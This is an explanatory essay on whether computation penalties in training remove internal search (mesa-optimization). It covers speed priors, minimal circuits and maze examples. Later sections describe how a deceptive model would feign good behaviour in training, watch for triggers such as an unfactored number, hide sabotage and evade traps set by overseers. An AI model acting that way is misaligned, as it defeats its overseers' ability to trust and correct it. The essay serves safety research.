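# Whether efficiency pressure during training compiles away internal optimizers in AI systems

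## What it would mean for training to compile an optimizer away

Mesa-optimization occurs when a trained neural network runs an optimization process of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and asked when training would produce such a network. One answer is that an internal optimizer should seldom last long in training. Comparing options takes computation, training often rewards using less of it, and a network that meets the same sort of problem millions of times can store the answers as rules, much as a practised driver stops thinking about the gears. Critics reply that training tasks are too varied for stored rules to cover, and that general problem-solving methods are worth the computation they use.

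Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs score well on a chosen measure. The process that adjusts them is the base optimizer. Today it is nearly always some form of gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that improve the score.

Suppose two networks are trained to get out of mazes. The first traces several routes internally, checks which of them reach the exit, and outputs the first step of the best one. This is search, which means generating candidate actions or plans at run time and evaluating them before choosing one. Because the network picks its route using an objective it represents internally, such as reaching the exit in few steps, it is a mesa-optimizer, or internal optimizer. The second network has learned a large stock of rules, such as "at a junction with a dead end on the left, turn right",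 and applies whichever rule fits without comparing options. Each rule is a heuristic, a learned mapping from a situation to an answer.

The two networks may take exactly the same steps on familiar mazes, so Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not optimize for anything, because its designer did all the searching beforehand. Compiling a program means translating it once, in advance, into instructions that a machine can execute quickly. By analogy, training compiles an optimizer away when it replaces run-time search with heuristics that give the same answers on the training tasks.

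The difference matters for safety because a mesa-optimizer's internal objective may differ from the one its programmers trained for. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, every door in the training mazes is red, so a network that searches for routes to doors earns the same reward as one that searches for routes to red things. In mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, the second network will competently plan routes to the wrong place. A small network that uses heuristics instead of search can also learn to head for the wrong object, but a network that searches can get there by routes that training never covered. Even so, Hubinger and colleagues treat the link between search and coherent goals as an assumption, and grant that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour they worry about.

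### Direct and amortized optimization

A distinction from statistics makes the idea of compiling more exact. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, separates systems that solve each problem when they meet it from systems that have learned to predict solutions. Write $x$ for a maze, $y$ for a route, and $f(y;x)$ for the cost of that route in that maze: its length, say, with a very large cost if it misses the exit. A direct optimizer computes

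$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_{y} f(y;x),$$

and it does so afresh for every maze. An amortized optimizer uses a function $g_\phi$, typically a neural network with parameters $\phi$, that maps a maze straight to a route. Training chooses the parameters:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(y^*,\, g_\phi(x))\big].$$

Here $D$ is a collection of mazes with their solutions, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's route lies from the solved one. The minimization now runs over parameters, once, and a new maze costs only one evaluation of $g_{\phi^*}(x)$. (Millidge states the pair for Bayesian inference, where the thing sought is a parameter of a probability distribution. The structure is the same.)

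"Amortization" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over many uses. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) reports that on one standard image-modelling task, a trained network produced answers to a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Training doesn't require solved examples. It can minimize the average of $f(g_\phi(x);x)$ directly, so that the objective shapes the parameters and is then no longer needed. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it never consults the objective when it runs, and semi-amortized if it does, usually to improve a first guess over several steps. A semi-amortized maze network might guess a route from the look of the maze and then repair it wherever it crosses a wall. According to Amos, full amortization works best when solutions are predictable from the problem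 and the range of problems is not too large. Much of the dispute over internal optimizers is about whether the training of modern networks meets those conditions.

Almost all of machine learning is amortized optimization in Millidge's sense. In these terms, the worry about mesa-optimizers is that amortized training will build a direct optimizer inside $g_\phi$, because for some problems the best way to output the right answer is to work it out. Millidge suspects that current architectures make this hard, because a forward pass (one run of a network from input to output) has a fixed number of layers and lacks the loops and branching that tree search uses. How much search a deep stack of layers can still do is an empirical question. Millidge also points out that a language model reads its own earlier output, so an optimizer could form across many forward passes even if none fits inside one.

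The two kinds of optimization work well together. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a learned policy to suggest promising moves and a tree search to examine them. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a similar hybrid, mostly amortized, but says he is quite uncertain.

### What counts as search

Whether training removes search depends partly on what counts as search, and two of the main participants in the debate define it differently. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) defines it as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is. Vendrov's central examples are gradient descent and A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that explores the most promising directions first. A thermostat, which compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference, is at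 the other end of the scale.

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) thinks this misdescribes how good problem-solvers work. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store does not list whole plans and score them. They notice that time is the tightest constraint, look for a gap in the calendar, and then choose a shop near wherever they will be. Wentworth therefore defines a general-purpose search process by its inputs and outputs. It takes in any problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Its key property is that it is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery produces a different plan when given a different goal. Heuristics are part of such a process. For instance, if we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest way to the exit is a straight line. The length of that line helps in choosing which corridor to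 try first, and this heuristic works for any start and any exit.

In the discussion under Vendrov's post, Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed over particular cases. Vendrov called human reasoning "not very search-like" because people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities when solving a problem, whereas A* evaluates millions on a realistic problem. Wentworth's definition of search also appeared to include Gauss–Jordan elimination, a fixed sequence of steps that solves a system of linear equations without ever considering a wrong answer. Vendrov thought it odd to call this search. Wentworth replied that the definition was not too broad because it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, and that the original argument for mesa-optimizers concerns general problem-solving anyway.

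A maze-solving network might begin training by trying hundreds of routes and end it by dividing each maze into regions, finding the gaps between them, and evaluating two or three routes at most. By Vendrov's definition, training has compiled away most of the search, but by Wentworth's it has kept the search and improved it, because the network still accepts any start and any exit. The two definitions would agree only if the network ended up with turn-by-turn rules tied to the mazes it was trained on.

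Counting candidates is an easier test to apply than retargetability, at least in principle, and it matches the ordinary meaning of "search" in Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But retargetability is more directly relevant to safety, because machinery that plans well for any goal will also plan well for a mistaken one. Neither criterion settles every case. *Searching for Search*, a later post, points out that researchers have clear examples of search but no satisfactory account of search in general.

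### Kinds of efficiency pressure

Efficiency pressure is anything in training that rewards using less computation. Different forms of it penalize different things, so an argument about one form may not apply to another.

The most common form is also the least like a charge. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, describe standard transformers as spreading computation uniformly across their input, and Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, say the same of most large language models. The usual accounting formula shows why. As *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) gives it, the training computation per token is

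$$6N + 12\, n_{\text{layers}}\, d_{\text{model}}\, L,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors), $n_{\text{layers}}$ the number of layers, $d_{\text{model}}$ their width and $L$ the length of the text. Nothing in it refers to what the network does with the token. The cost is only "about" the same everywhere because attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, costs more in longer texts.

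A network saves no computation by finishing early within a forward pass. A layer that compares routes uses as much computation as one that looks up a turn or one that does nothing useful. But search does use up capacity. If a maze network has twelve layers and comparing routes occupies ten, two remain for reading the maze and producing the answer. Vendrov's argument rests on this kind of competition. When computation and memory are fixed, search uses some that could have gone into a better policy. This pressure exists only where capacity is scarce. If a network has layers to spare, or no better policy is available for the task, this pressure does not push gradient descent to remove a search that works.

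An explicit penalty behaves differently, because it puts a price on time. Moosa and colleagues built a transformer that can apply the same block of layers to a token again and again, with a small module that decides when to stop. Its training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \gamma L_{\text{C}},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ measures errors in prediction, $L_{\text{C}}$ rises with the expected number of repetitions, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. If each repetition let a maze network extend its routes by one more step, dropping a needless repetition would lower the loss even with capacity to spare. Theorists consider a related penalty on the size of the circuit that computes the answer, and argue that penalties of these kinds favour precomputed rules. Raposo and colleagues imposed a cap instead: only a set number of tokens may pass through the main computations of a given layer,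 and the network learns which ones.

Language models that reason in writing face another pressure, because every token of their chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning they produce before an answer, requires a forward pass. Longer reasoning therefore takes more computation. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simple penalized reward of $1 - \gamma \ell$ for a correct answer of $\ell$ tokens and 0 for a wrong one. With $\gamma$ at 0.0001, a correct answer earns 0.8 if it takes 2,000 tokens and 0.95 if it takes 500. Developers use such penalties on current models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI combined a linear length penalty with an adjustable budget and gave no reward for correctness to a model that ran out of budget. The trained model needed fewer tokens to reach a given score on a software-engineering test, but it also kept improving at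 larger budgets than before. Such a penalty acts only on the text. If a model stops writing out alternatives, it may have learned a rule that makes them unnecessary, or it may now compare them inside the forward pass, which adds no tokens.

Developers can also shrink a network after training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes pruning, which removes weights or channels that contribute little, quantization, which stores numbers less precisely, and distillation, which trains a smaller "student" network to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". Distillation is the closest of the three to amortization, because a teacher that searches gives the student solved examples from which it might learn rules. Without further training, pruning and quantization offer no obvious way for new rules to form.

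Compiling an optimizer away requires that the answers stay right, but compression often breaks a procedure before anything replaces it. Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026), in *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope*, compressed small networks that solve hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes by running one block of weights many times. Pruning a quarter of a network's structure, or distilling the network into a smaller student, produced a network that could not solve a single puzzle. Quantization sometimes did far less damage. *UniComp* (2026) reports a similar weakness in larger language models, where one pruning method preserved about 84% of a model's performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests.

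### Four outcomes

A network that answers by rule at the end of training may have got there in more than one way, and a network that still searches may do so rarely or in an altered form. The evidence has to separate four cases:

- Search never forms. The maze network learns turns from the start, and at no point in training does it compare routes.
- Search forms and disappears. The network compares routes for a time, then training replaces the comparison with rules that give the same answers.
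- Search stays, but the network uses it less often. It applies rules in familiar mazes and compares routes when the rules give no clear answer.
- Search merges with heuristics. The network still compares routes, but learned rules propose a few good ones and discard the rest early.

Training compiles an optimizer away, in the strict sense, only if the network once contained a search process that then disappeared. Researchers cannot tell from a finished network whether search disappeared or never formed, so they have to examine copies saved during training. A network that still searches, but less often, is easy to mistake for one that has lost the ability, because tests on familiar problems would reveal only learned heuristics. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* predicts that systems in rich environments will optimize some of the time and otherwise rely on learned heuristics,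 because optimizing every output directly would be intractable.

The hardest case to classify is a network that mixes search with heuristics. Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, argue that researchers should look for a messy stack of heuristics and search-like parts spread through the network, rather than expect a separate optimizer module. Wentworth adds that a search process can run faster by storing solutions to common subproblems and still be search. Vendrov accepts that networks may learn such mixtures, but argues that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action. Vendrov therefore doubts that the word "search" still fits when a network relies almost entirely on heuristics.

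For safety, the worst mistake would be to conclude that training has removed an optimizer when the network only uses it less often. A maze network that plans only in unusual mazes would seem to have nothing but harmless habits in every ordinary test. It would pursue its own objective only in the unusual mazes, where nobody had checked what that objective was.

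## What a penalty on computation selects for, in theory

The work of finding a good route through a maze can happen during training or when the network runs. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits of optimization power, where each bit halves the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) under consideration. They hypothesize that each level of performance requires a minimum number of bits. The base optimizer can supply them by selecting a finely tuned network, or the network can supply them by selecting among its own actions. A time penalty applies only to work at run time, so it pushes the base optimizer to work out heuristics in advance, leaving the network less to do.

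This precomputation argument partly holds even without an explicit penalty, because developers usually spend far more computation on training a model than on running it once. For many models of 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected the base optimizer to do most of the optimization and produce a network of heuristics. Tic-tac-toe is an extreme case, where a few rules give perfect play and a network would gain nothing by looking ahead.

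A preference for short descriptions has the opposite effect. Suppose training contains a single long maze, whose correct route passes 10,000 junctions with two ways forward at each. A list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. A general route-finding program may take only a few hundred bytes, so a base optimizer that selects for short programs could produce one that solves every maze, even though training contained only one maze. The list is much faster to use, because it needs one step per junction while the program has to explore dead ends. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect penalties on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and penalties on running time to disfavour them.

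Real training favours simplicity and also limits computation time. Penalties on large parameters and reusing the same weights in several places push towards simplicity, while a fixed number of layers limits time. A network that can save intermediate results and return to them can compute for longer than its layers alone would allow. Gradient descent also has to be able to reach the favoured program. It moves by small improvements, and a search procedure may be useless until most of its parts are in place. Working out which program scores best under a penalty therefore does not show that training would find it.

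### Daemons in small circuits

Theorists have studied the question mostly through Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither a minimal-depth nor a minimal-size circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, though they called the conjecture speculative.

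The conjecture builds on Paul Christiano's (2018) question in *Open question* of whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon". Christiano imagined searching for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past and using it to predict the future. The search might find an agent with its own goals that predicts well only because it has worked out that the search discards poor predictors. It might stop predicting well in new conditions. Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favours short programs and ignores how long they run, but suspected that selecting purely for computational efficiency would prevent them.

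The intuition is that a daemon does unnecessary work. Suppose that on every input it considers whether to predict well and always concludes that it should. A circuit with that conclusion built in would be smaller and give the same predictions, and it could never reach a different conclusion. Christiano also argued that whatever useful computation the daemon performs must already exist inside it as a smaller circuit, which could do the job alone.

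This is hard to turn into a proof. The natural approach is to describe a procedure that takes any circuit containing a daemon and returns a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. But cryptographic methods can scramble the daemon together with the useful computation so thoroughly that no efficient procedure can tell which gates do what or cut the daemon out. Christiano concluded that this rules out most of the obvious strategies. The smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to show that it does without giving an efficient way to build it.

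Christiano's shortcut also removes less than the conjecture about mesa-optimizers requires. It cuts out reasoning about *whether* to do the task. A network that compares routes only to find the exit is a mesa-optimizer, but it does no such reasoning, so the shortcut leaves it unchanged. To rule it out, one would have to show that a smaller circuit can also skip reasoning about *how* to do the task.

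### When the smallest circuit has to learn

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that for some tasks, a penalty on computation cannot rule out deceptive policies. Here, a deceptive policy is one that does well in training but fails on some input in a way that serves a different objective. The argument begins with tasks that themselves require learning, such as "classify this image according to these labelled examples". The labels change from task to task, so a circuit cannot have the right classifier built in. The fastest way for a circuit to handle all such tasks may be to train a small model internally on the examples and then run it.

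1. Take a collection $\mathcal{T}$ of tasks. Each has its own situations, actions and rewards, and $V_T(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect on task $T$.
2. Let $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ be the smallest circuit whose average reward over the collection is at least some bound $B$. Assume that this circuit works by searching for a good policy for the task in front of it and then running that policy.
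3. Assume that on at least one task, $T_{\text{bad}}$, the policy it finds is deceptive.
4. Merge the collection into a single task $T^*$, which begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random and then stays within it.

The expected reward on the merged task is just the average over the originals:

$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}} V_T(\pi).$$

A circuit therefore reaches the bound $B$ on $T^*$ exactly when it reaches $B$ on average over $\mathcal{T}$. The smallest circuit that does so is $\pi_{\text{learn}}$ again, and it runs a deceptive policy whenever $T^*$ begins in $T_{\text{bad}}$.

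As one commenter pointed out under the post, the proof's formal steps use neither a property of deception nor the assumption that the circuit searches. The same steps would carry any bad behaviour of a smallest circuit from a collection of tasks to a single merged task. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general and explained that the account of search was meant to make its assumptions plausible. So the proof assumes, in step 2, that small circuits search, and does not establish it. If the assumption is right, there are tasks on which even the harshest penalty on circuit size leaves an internal search in place, because every circuit without one is larger or performs worse.

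Hubinger defends the assumption by comparing how lookup tables and learning algorithms scale with the number of learning problems. A circuit that stores an answer for every problem has to grow as problems are added, while a learning algorithm takes about the same time on each problem however many there are. The smallest circuit will probably be a lookup table when there are few problems, but with enough of them, a circuit that runs the learning algorithm becomes smaller.

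In the comments, Rohin Shah found the assumption strange. He argued that people use machine learning for image recognition because they cannot write an image-recognition program directly. If someone could find such a program, it would be faster than one that first had to learn. People hope a speed requirement will remove deception because they expect it to remove all unnecessary computation. By the same reasoning, it should remove the search and leave only the search's output. A program that faced several tasks could use nested if-statements to identify the current one, then run the best policy for it. In a fully predictable environment, it would need only the one sequence of actions that succeeds. Shah granted that a table might have to be exponentially larger in an environment with randomness, but thought a program could build something like a table out of higher-level abstractions.

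Hubinger replied that a minimal circuit has to be small in width as well as depth, so a giant lookup table would certainly not be minimal. Even if only speed counted, some sets of tasks would be too large for a table. Hubinger's example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly stepping downhill. Hubinger would be surprised if anything much different were faster for the infinite set of all convex functions, and for a large finite set, looking up the right entry might take longer than running the descent.

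Shah first replied that the smallest circuit and the fastest program should be much the same, but later withdrew that point. Shah also conceded that a lookup table could not be the fastest solution for infinitely many inputs, though any real system meets only finitely many. Shah still expected the fastest program to be a combination of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. On this view, one uses learning at run time when one does not know enough to write the heuristics down. The exchange ended without resolving the main disagreement.

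Whether Shah or Hubinger is right depends on the family of problems. If every function in the family is a quadratic $ax^2+bx+c$ with $a>0$, the minimum is at $x=-b/2a$, and this single formula replaces the descent. The formula is neither a table nor a search, and it is the kind of solution Shah had in mind. No comparable formula covers convex functions in general. Neither Shah nor Hubinger had a way to estimate how many of the problems a trained network handles can be solved by such a formula.

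### A fixed budget instead of a penalty

Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and depth the developers have already chosen, rather than finding the smallest circuit that meets a standard. Vendrov argues that this undermines the best-known reason for expecting networks to learn search, which is that a search procedure is a compressed version of the policy it produces.

The compression argument relies on description length, which ignores running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It probably has the shortest description of any sorting method, but it is extremely slow. Human programmers tend to favour short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, which may be why search comes to mind so readily as a solution. Deep learning instead starts with a fixed budget, something like 50 serial steps,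 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results, and optimizes the parameters to give the best approximate answer within it. Vendrov sees no reason to expect the resulting program to resemble search, and thinks it might well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

Vendrov attaches several caveats:

- The argument covers search only. Gradient descent might still favour networks that represent a desired outcome and steer towards it, as a thermostat does.
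- Some domains, such as randomly generated mazes, have few regularities to exploit. Where no shortcut exists, search costs little extra, and a bias towards simplicity could decide the matter in its favour.
- Evolution had to pass its designs through a compact genome, which rewards short descriptions. Gradient descent currently has no such bottleneck, but future training methods might, for example if they spread training over many machines with slow connections between them.

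When asked how this fits with the minimal-circuit argument, Vendrov replied that it is an argument against Hubinger's premise. If search is not the most efficient method for modern tasks and architectures, the smallest circuit will not contain it. Vendrov also noted that Hubinger was asking about the worst case, whether a time penalty can rule out deception, while the budget argument concerns what usually happens. A few tasks whose smallest circuit performs search would therefore be enough to support Hubinger's point without contradicting Vendrov's general expectation.

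Wentworth gave two further reasons to expect search. One is that good heuristics are often general-purpose. A problem-solver can produce them by relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version. For example, ignoring a maze's walls gives the straight-line distance as a heuristic. These heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so the same ones can serve many goals. A search that uses them examines few candidates, so it may take only modest computation from the rest of the network.

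The other reason is that search is recursive. A large problem such as a shopping trip breaks into smaller ones (find a free hour, then find a shop nearby), and a general procedure can take each of these as input too. A network that has the procedure can use it at every level, whereas heuristics for each kind of subproblem would each take up their own space.

Vendrov replied that the existence of general-purpose ways to generate heuristics is a strong argument for inner optimizers that look something like A*, and added Wentworth's points to the list of caveats. Vendrov accepted the recursion argument only for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. In a standard transformer each layer has its own weights, so a procedure that runs at five levels within one forward pass needs five copies. Transformers that loop over one block of layers avoid this restriction, and language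 models that write out a chain of thought avoid it to some extent.

Vendrov still rejected the compression argument itself. Wentworth holds that a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it fills a larger volume of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours parameters with a small overall magnitude, which need not mean a short description. He added that if most parameters were free, developers should have been able to distil a model like GPT-3 into one with 10 to 100 times fewer, but in 2022 they managed only about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. That evidence is weaker now, because models with a tenth of GPT-3's parameters have matched it on many tests, mostly through longer training on more text. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, offered calculations suggesting that solutions built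 from fewer and smaller independent features do occupy more volume, so favouring small magnitude might have a similar effect to favouring short descriptions. Vendrov said that a proof of this would change the conclusion.

### Depth, size and running time

Arguments about "the fastest program" depend on how speed is measured. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger (2022) uses "speed prior" for a family of preferences for programs or circuits that need less computation. Some are based on the number of gates in a circuit, and others on its depth. Others combine a program's description length with the number of steps it takes, either on its slowest input or on average.

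These measures can favour opposite designs. Suppose training includes about a billion ten-by-ten mazes that differ only in which of thirty possible walls are present, and a circuit has to output the first step towards the exit. A lookup table can be a tree of two-way switches with one level for each wall, which makes it only thirty levels deep but requires about a billion switches. A circuit that searches outwards from the entrance, one cell at a time, may need a hundred rounds and so at least a hundred levels. But each round updates only a hundred cells, and roughly a hundred thousand gates should be enough for the whole search. Between these two designs, a penalty on depth selects the table and a penalty on size selects the search.

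Average running time brings in a third design. Let a program first apply quick rules, which take 10 steps and settle 99% of mazes, and search for 10,000 steps only when they fail. Its average running time is

$$10 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 110$$

steps, against 10,000 for a program that always searches. On its slowest input it takes 10,010 steps, slightly more than if it had searched straight away. A penalty on average time therefore strongly rewards using search less often. It exerts little pressure to give search up, since that would save only another 100 steps on average and leave 1% of the mazes unsolved. A circuit cannot economize in this way, because every gate counts towards its size whether or not a particular input needs it.

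Most of the explicit penalties developers use, whether on repeated layers or on the length of a chain of thought, apply to average computation. By this reasoning, they should be more likely to produce networks that search in a minority of cases than networks that can no longer search. A standard forward pass has no average computation to reduce, but it caps depth, which favours stored answers, and the number of parameters, which limits how many answers a network can store.

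According to Hubinger, a strong enough penalty on depth or running time produces a lookup table that memorizes everything. In the maze example, a table would score better than even the program with quick rules, as long as storage was not penalized. Any usable speed prior therefore has to include some preference for simplicity, and its effects depend on the balance between speed and simplicity. For running time, this preference is mathematically necessary because infinitely many programs run equally fast, and speed alone cannot assign them probabilities that add up to one. Circuit size avoids the problem because the number of gates is itself a kind of description length.

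A commenter under the post qualified the claim about tables, pointing out that a table's depth grows with the logarithm of its number of entries, so a large enough table is deeper than any rule of constant depth, such as "output the last bit of the input". Hubinger answered that realistic tasks have no solution that shallow. The same commenter proposed a measure closer to physical hardware, in which wires take up space and signals take time to travel along them. Under that measure, a table with a billion entries is no longer quick to consult, because some entries must lie hundreds of gate-widths away. Hubinger regarded this measure as essentially a penalty on circuit size.

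Developers may also find it easier to penalize a model's depth than its size. As models grow, their performance on new data often gets worse around the size at which they can only just fit the training data, then improves again, a pattern called double descent. Hubinger notes that choosing the smallest model that fits the data would therefore select exactly the worst size. Depth shows no such effect, since models with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. A penalty on depth may therefore reduce performance the least, and depth is the measure that most favors stored answers.

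### Deception as extra work

Much of the interest in speed priors comes from the hope that they would prevent deception. In the usual account, a deceptive model has an objective different from the training objective, and it behaves well because it has inferred that doing so protects its own objective. An honest model doesn't need that reasoning. The hope relies on a narrower form of the precomputation argument, because the penalty has to remove only one piece of run-time reasoning.

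*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (Shavit, 2022) compares three mesa-optimizer designs. The honest design stores a good stand-in for the training objective and optimizes it. The "simple deceptive" design stores only the simplest possible objective, so in every episode it has to work out that it needs to pass training before pursuing that objective, and then what the current training objective is. The "fast deceptive" design stores both objectives and checks which to pursue, for example by looking for the factors of a famous large number that nobody had factored when the system was trained.

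The fast deceptive design is slightly slower than the honest one because of its check, and slightly more complex because of its second objective, so neither kind of penalty favours it. The simple deceptive design has a shorter description than the honest one but takes longer to run. Let $K$ be the extra description length that the honest design needs in order to store the objective, $t$ the extra time that the deceptive design needs in order to work it out, and $\lambda$ the amount of description length that training would trade for one unit of time. Leaving aside smaller terms, which also favour honesty, the honest design wins when

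$$\lambda t > K.$$

The argument holds only if storing a fact takes fewer resources than deriving it again. Shavit expects this to be true in most cases, because a network that derives a fact by search has to consider several wrong candidates first. Chess programs offer a rough comparison, since it takes an exponential increase in computing power to make up for a few years of improvements to their search heuristics. Shavit calls the argument an intuition and invites others to measure the exchange rate between storage and computation in real models.

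Shavit suggests starting training with very little thinking time and adding more in small steps until the model performs well. The honest design should reach good performance first, because the deceptive designs have to do everything it does and more. But all three designs use the same search routine, so even a penalty that works as Shavit hopes would leave an internal optimizer. Shavit acknowledges that this optimizer's stored objective could also be a poor guide outside training.

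Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) estimates how much extra computation a deceptive model would use and how many parameters it would save. In a hypothetical network with 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input, a model that takes ten steps to conclude that good behaviour in training serves its own ends would spend about 0.1% of the available computation on deception. An honest model would have to represent a more complicated goal, but Carlsmith supposes that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth (0.0001%) of a trillion-parameter model. Training would therefore favour deception only if saving 0.0001% of parameters outweighed using an extra 0.1% of computation, which Carlsmith thinks is unlikely.

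Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy, and it depends on those ten steps delaying useful work. A network that could reason about its situation in parallel with the task might lose nothing. Both quantities may also be too small to matter. Unless training optimizes very hard, other choices, such as how early developers stop it, could easily outweigh a difference of 0.1%.

The estimate covers only the decision to behave well. Carlsmith argues that a deceptive model would also have to keep checking whether the time had come to act on its own goals, which could be demanding if its overseers were setting traps for it. If it sabotaged its work in the meantime, it would have to hide the sabotage and keep its cover stories consistent. A model much more capable than its overseers might find all of this easy, and a model could avoid the extra computation that sabotage requires by not sabotaging its work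 while it waits.

Memory weakens the speed argument. Hubinger points out that if a deceptive model can store its conclusion about what training rewards, it is penalized only for the time it takes to look that conclusion up. Shavit makes a similar exception for networks that carry memory from one episode to the next, since they can make a deduction once and reuse it in every later episode, and therefore recommends that developers avoid such memory. Carlsmith adds that a stored conclusion takes up space much as a goal does, which reduces the advantage of having a simple goal. Once the conclusion "do well in training" produces good behaviour by itself, gradient descent might also fix it in place and discard the goals that first led to it, in which case training would have compiled the deception away. But a model cannot store the answer to whether now is a good time to act, because that answer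 changes with the situation.

Hubinger's other reply concerns circuits that learn at run time. A speed prior favours a circuit that finds a workable algorithm quickly, and the first algorithm a quick search finds is more likely to be simple to specify than fast to run. Selection for speed in training could then become selection for simplicity inside the network, which is the bias that worried Christiano. Hubinger concedes that simplicity priors may have a similar flaw, since the simplest search procedure may not use the same measure of simplicity as the process that selected it. Shavit doubts that optimizers would keep nesting inside one another and finds no sign of it in nature, but Hubinger's argument requires only one inner search.

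## How varied or novel tasks must be before internal search pays

The more unrelated mazes a network must solve, the harder it is to store answers for all of them. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to describe how this favours search.

Suppose an environment has $N$ different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training applies $P$ bits of optimization power in total, an amount roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Some of it, $f(x)$, goes into building a network that can apply $x$ bits of its own to each instance at run time. The rest goes into tuning rules, and training has to divide it among all $N$ instances. The network's own $x$ bits need no dividing, because it directs all of them at the instance in front of it. Each instance therefore receives

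$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training picks the $x$ that makes this total as large as possible, with $f(x)$ no greater than $P$. One more bit of run-time optimization helps on every instance, so it is worth up to $N$ bits of training effort.

Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ unspecified. For illustration, let $P=1000$ and $f(x)=10x^2$, so each bit of search is harder to build than the last. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives $1-20x/N=0$, or $x=N/20$.

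| Distinct instances ($N$) | Best $x$ | Bits per instance with search | Bits per instance from rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1,000.03 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With one instance, search adds almost nothing. With 200 or more, building the searcher uses the whole training budget, so $x$ stays at its maximum of 10.

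$N$ counts meaningfully different instances of the environment, not training examples. A million mazes count as one instance if the rule "keep one hand on the wall" solves them all. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ is somewhat vague, since an environment might have the same broad features every time but random details. Because $N$ can't be measured from a dataset, the model predicts the direction of task variety's effect but doesn't give a number.

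The table has no sharp threshold because the first fraction of a bit takes almost nothing to build, which is unlikely for a real search procedure. If building any searcher took an extra 250 bits, search would not be worthwhile below 100 instances, and the best $x$ would jump from 0 to 5 at 100. Researchers have measured diversity thresholds in small trained networks, though for learning from examples rather than planning.

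*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* describes a start-up problem of this sort in a simulation of evolving neural networks. The simulated foragers can spend part of their lives learning, which leaves less time for feeding. In populations that began with random networks, the learning period could shrink towards zero before learning had become useful. The researchers therefore fixed it at 20 episodes for the first 10,000 generations before letting it evolve. Learning then persisted across a broad range of environments. Learning is not the same as search, but both take time at run time, and here selection kept a time-consuming ability that it might never have produced unaided.

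Longer training makes search less important but doesn't eliminate it. Below the ceiling, the best $x$ doesn't depend on $P$. With 100 instances and ten times the training, $x$ is still 5, but rules now supply 97.5 bits per instance instead of 7.5. This assumes, however, that extra bits always help. If 12 bits per instance were enough for perfect play, rules alone would reach that level at $P=1200$, and search would be redundant. Even then, training wouldn't create pressure to remove search unless it penalized search.

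### Putting a price on search

The formula of Hubinger and colleagues contains no such price. The following extension, which is not in their paper, subtracts a charge of $\lambda$ for each bit of run-time optimization:

$$\frac{1000-10x^2}{N}+x-\lambda x.$$

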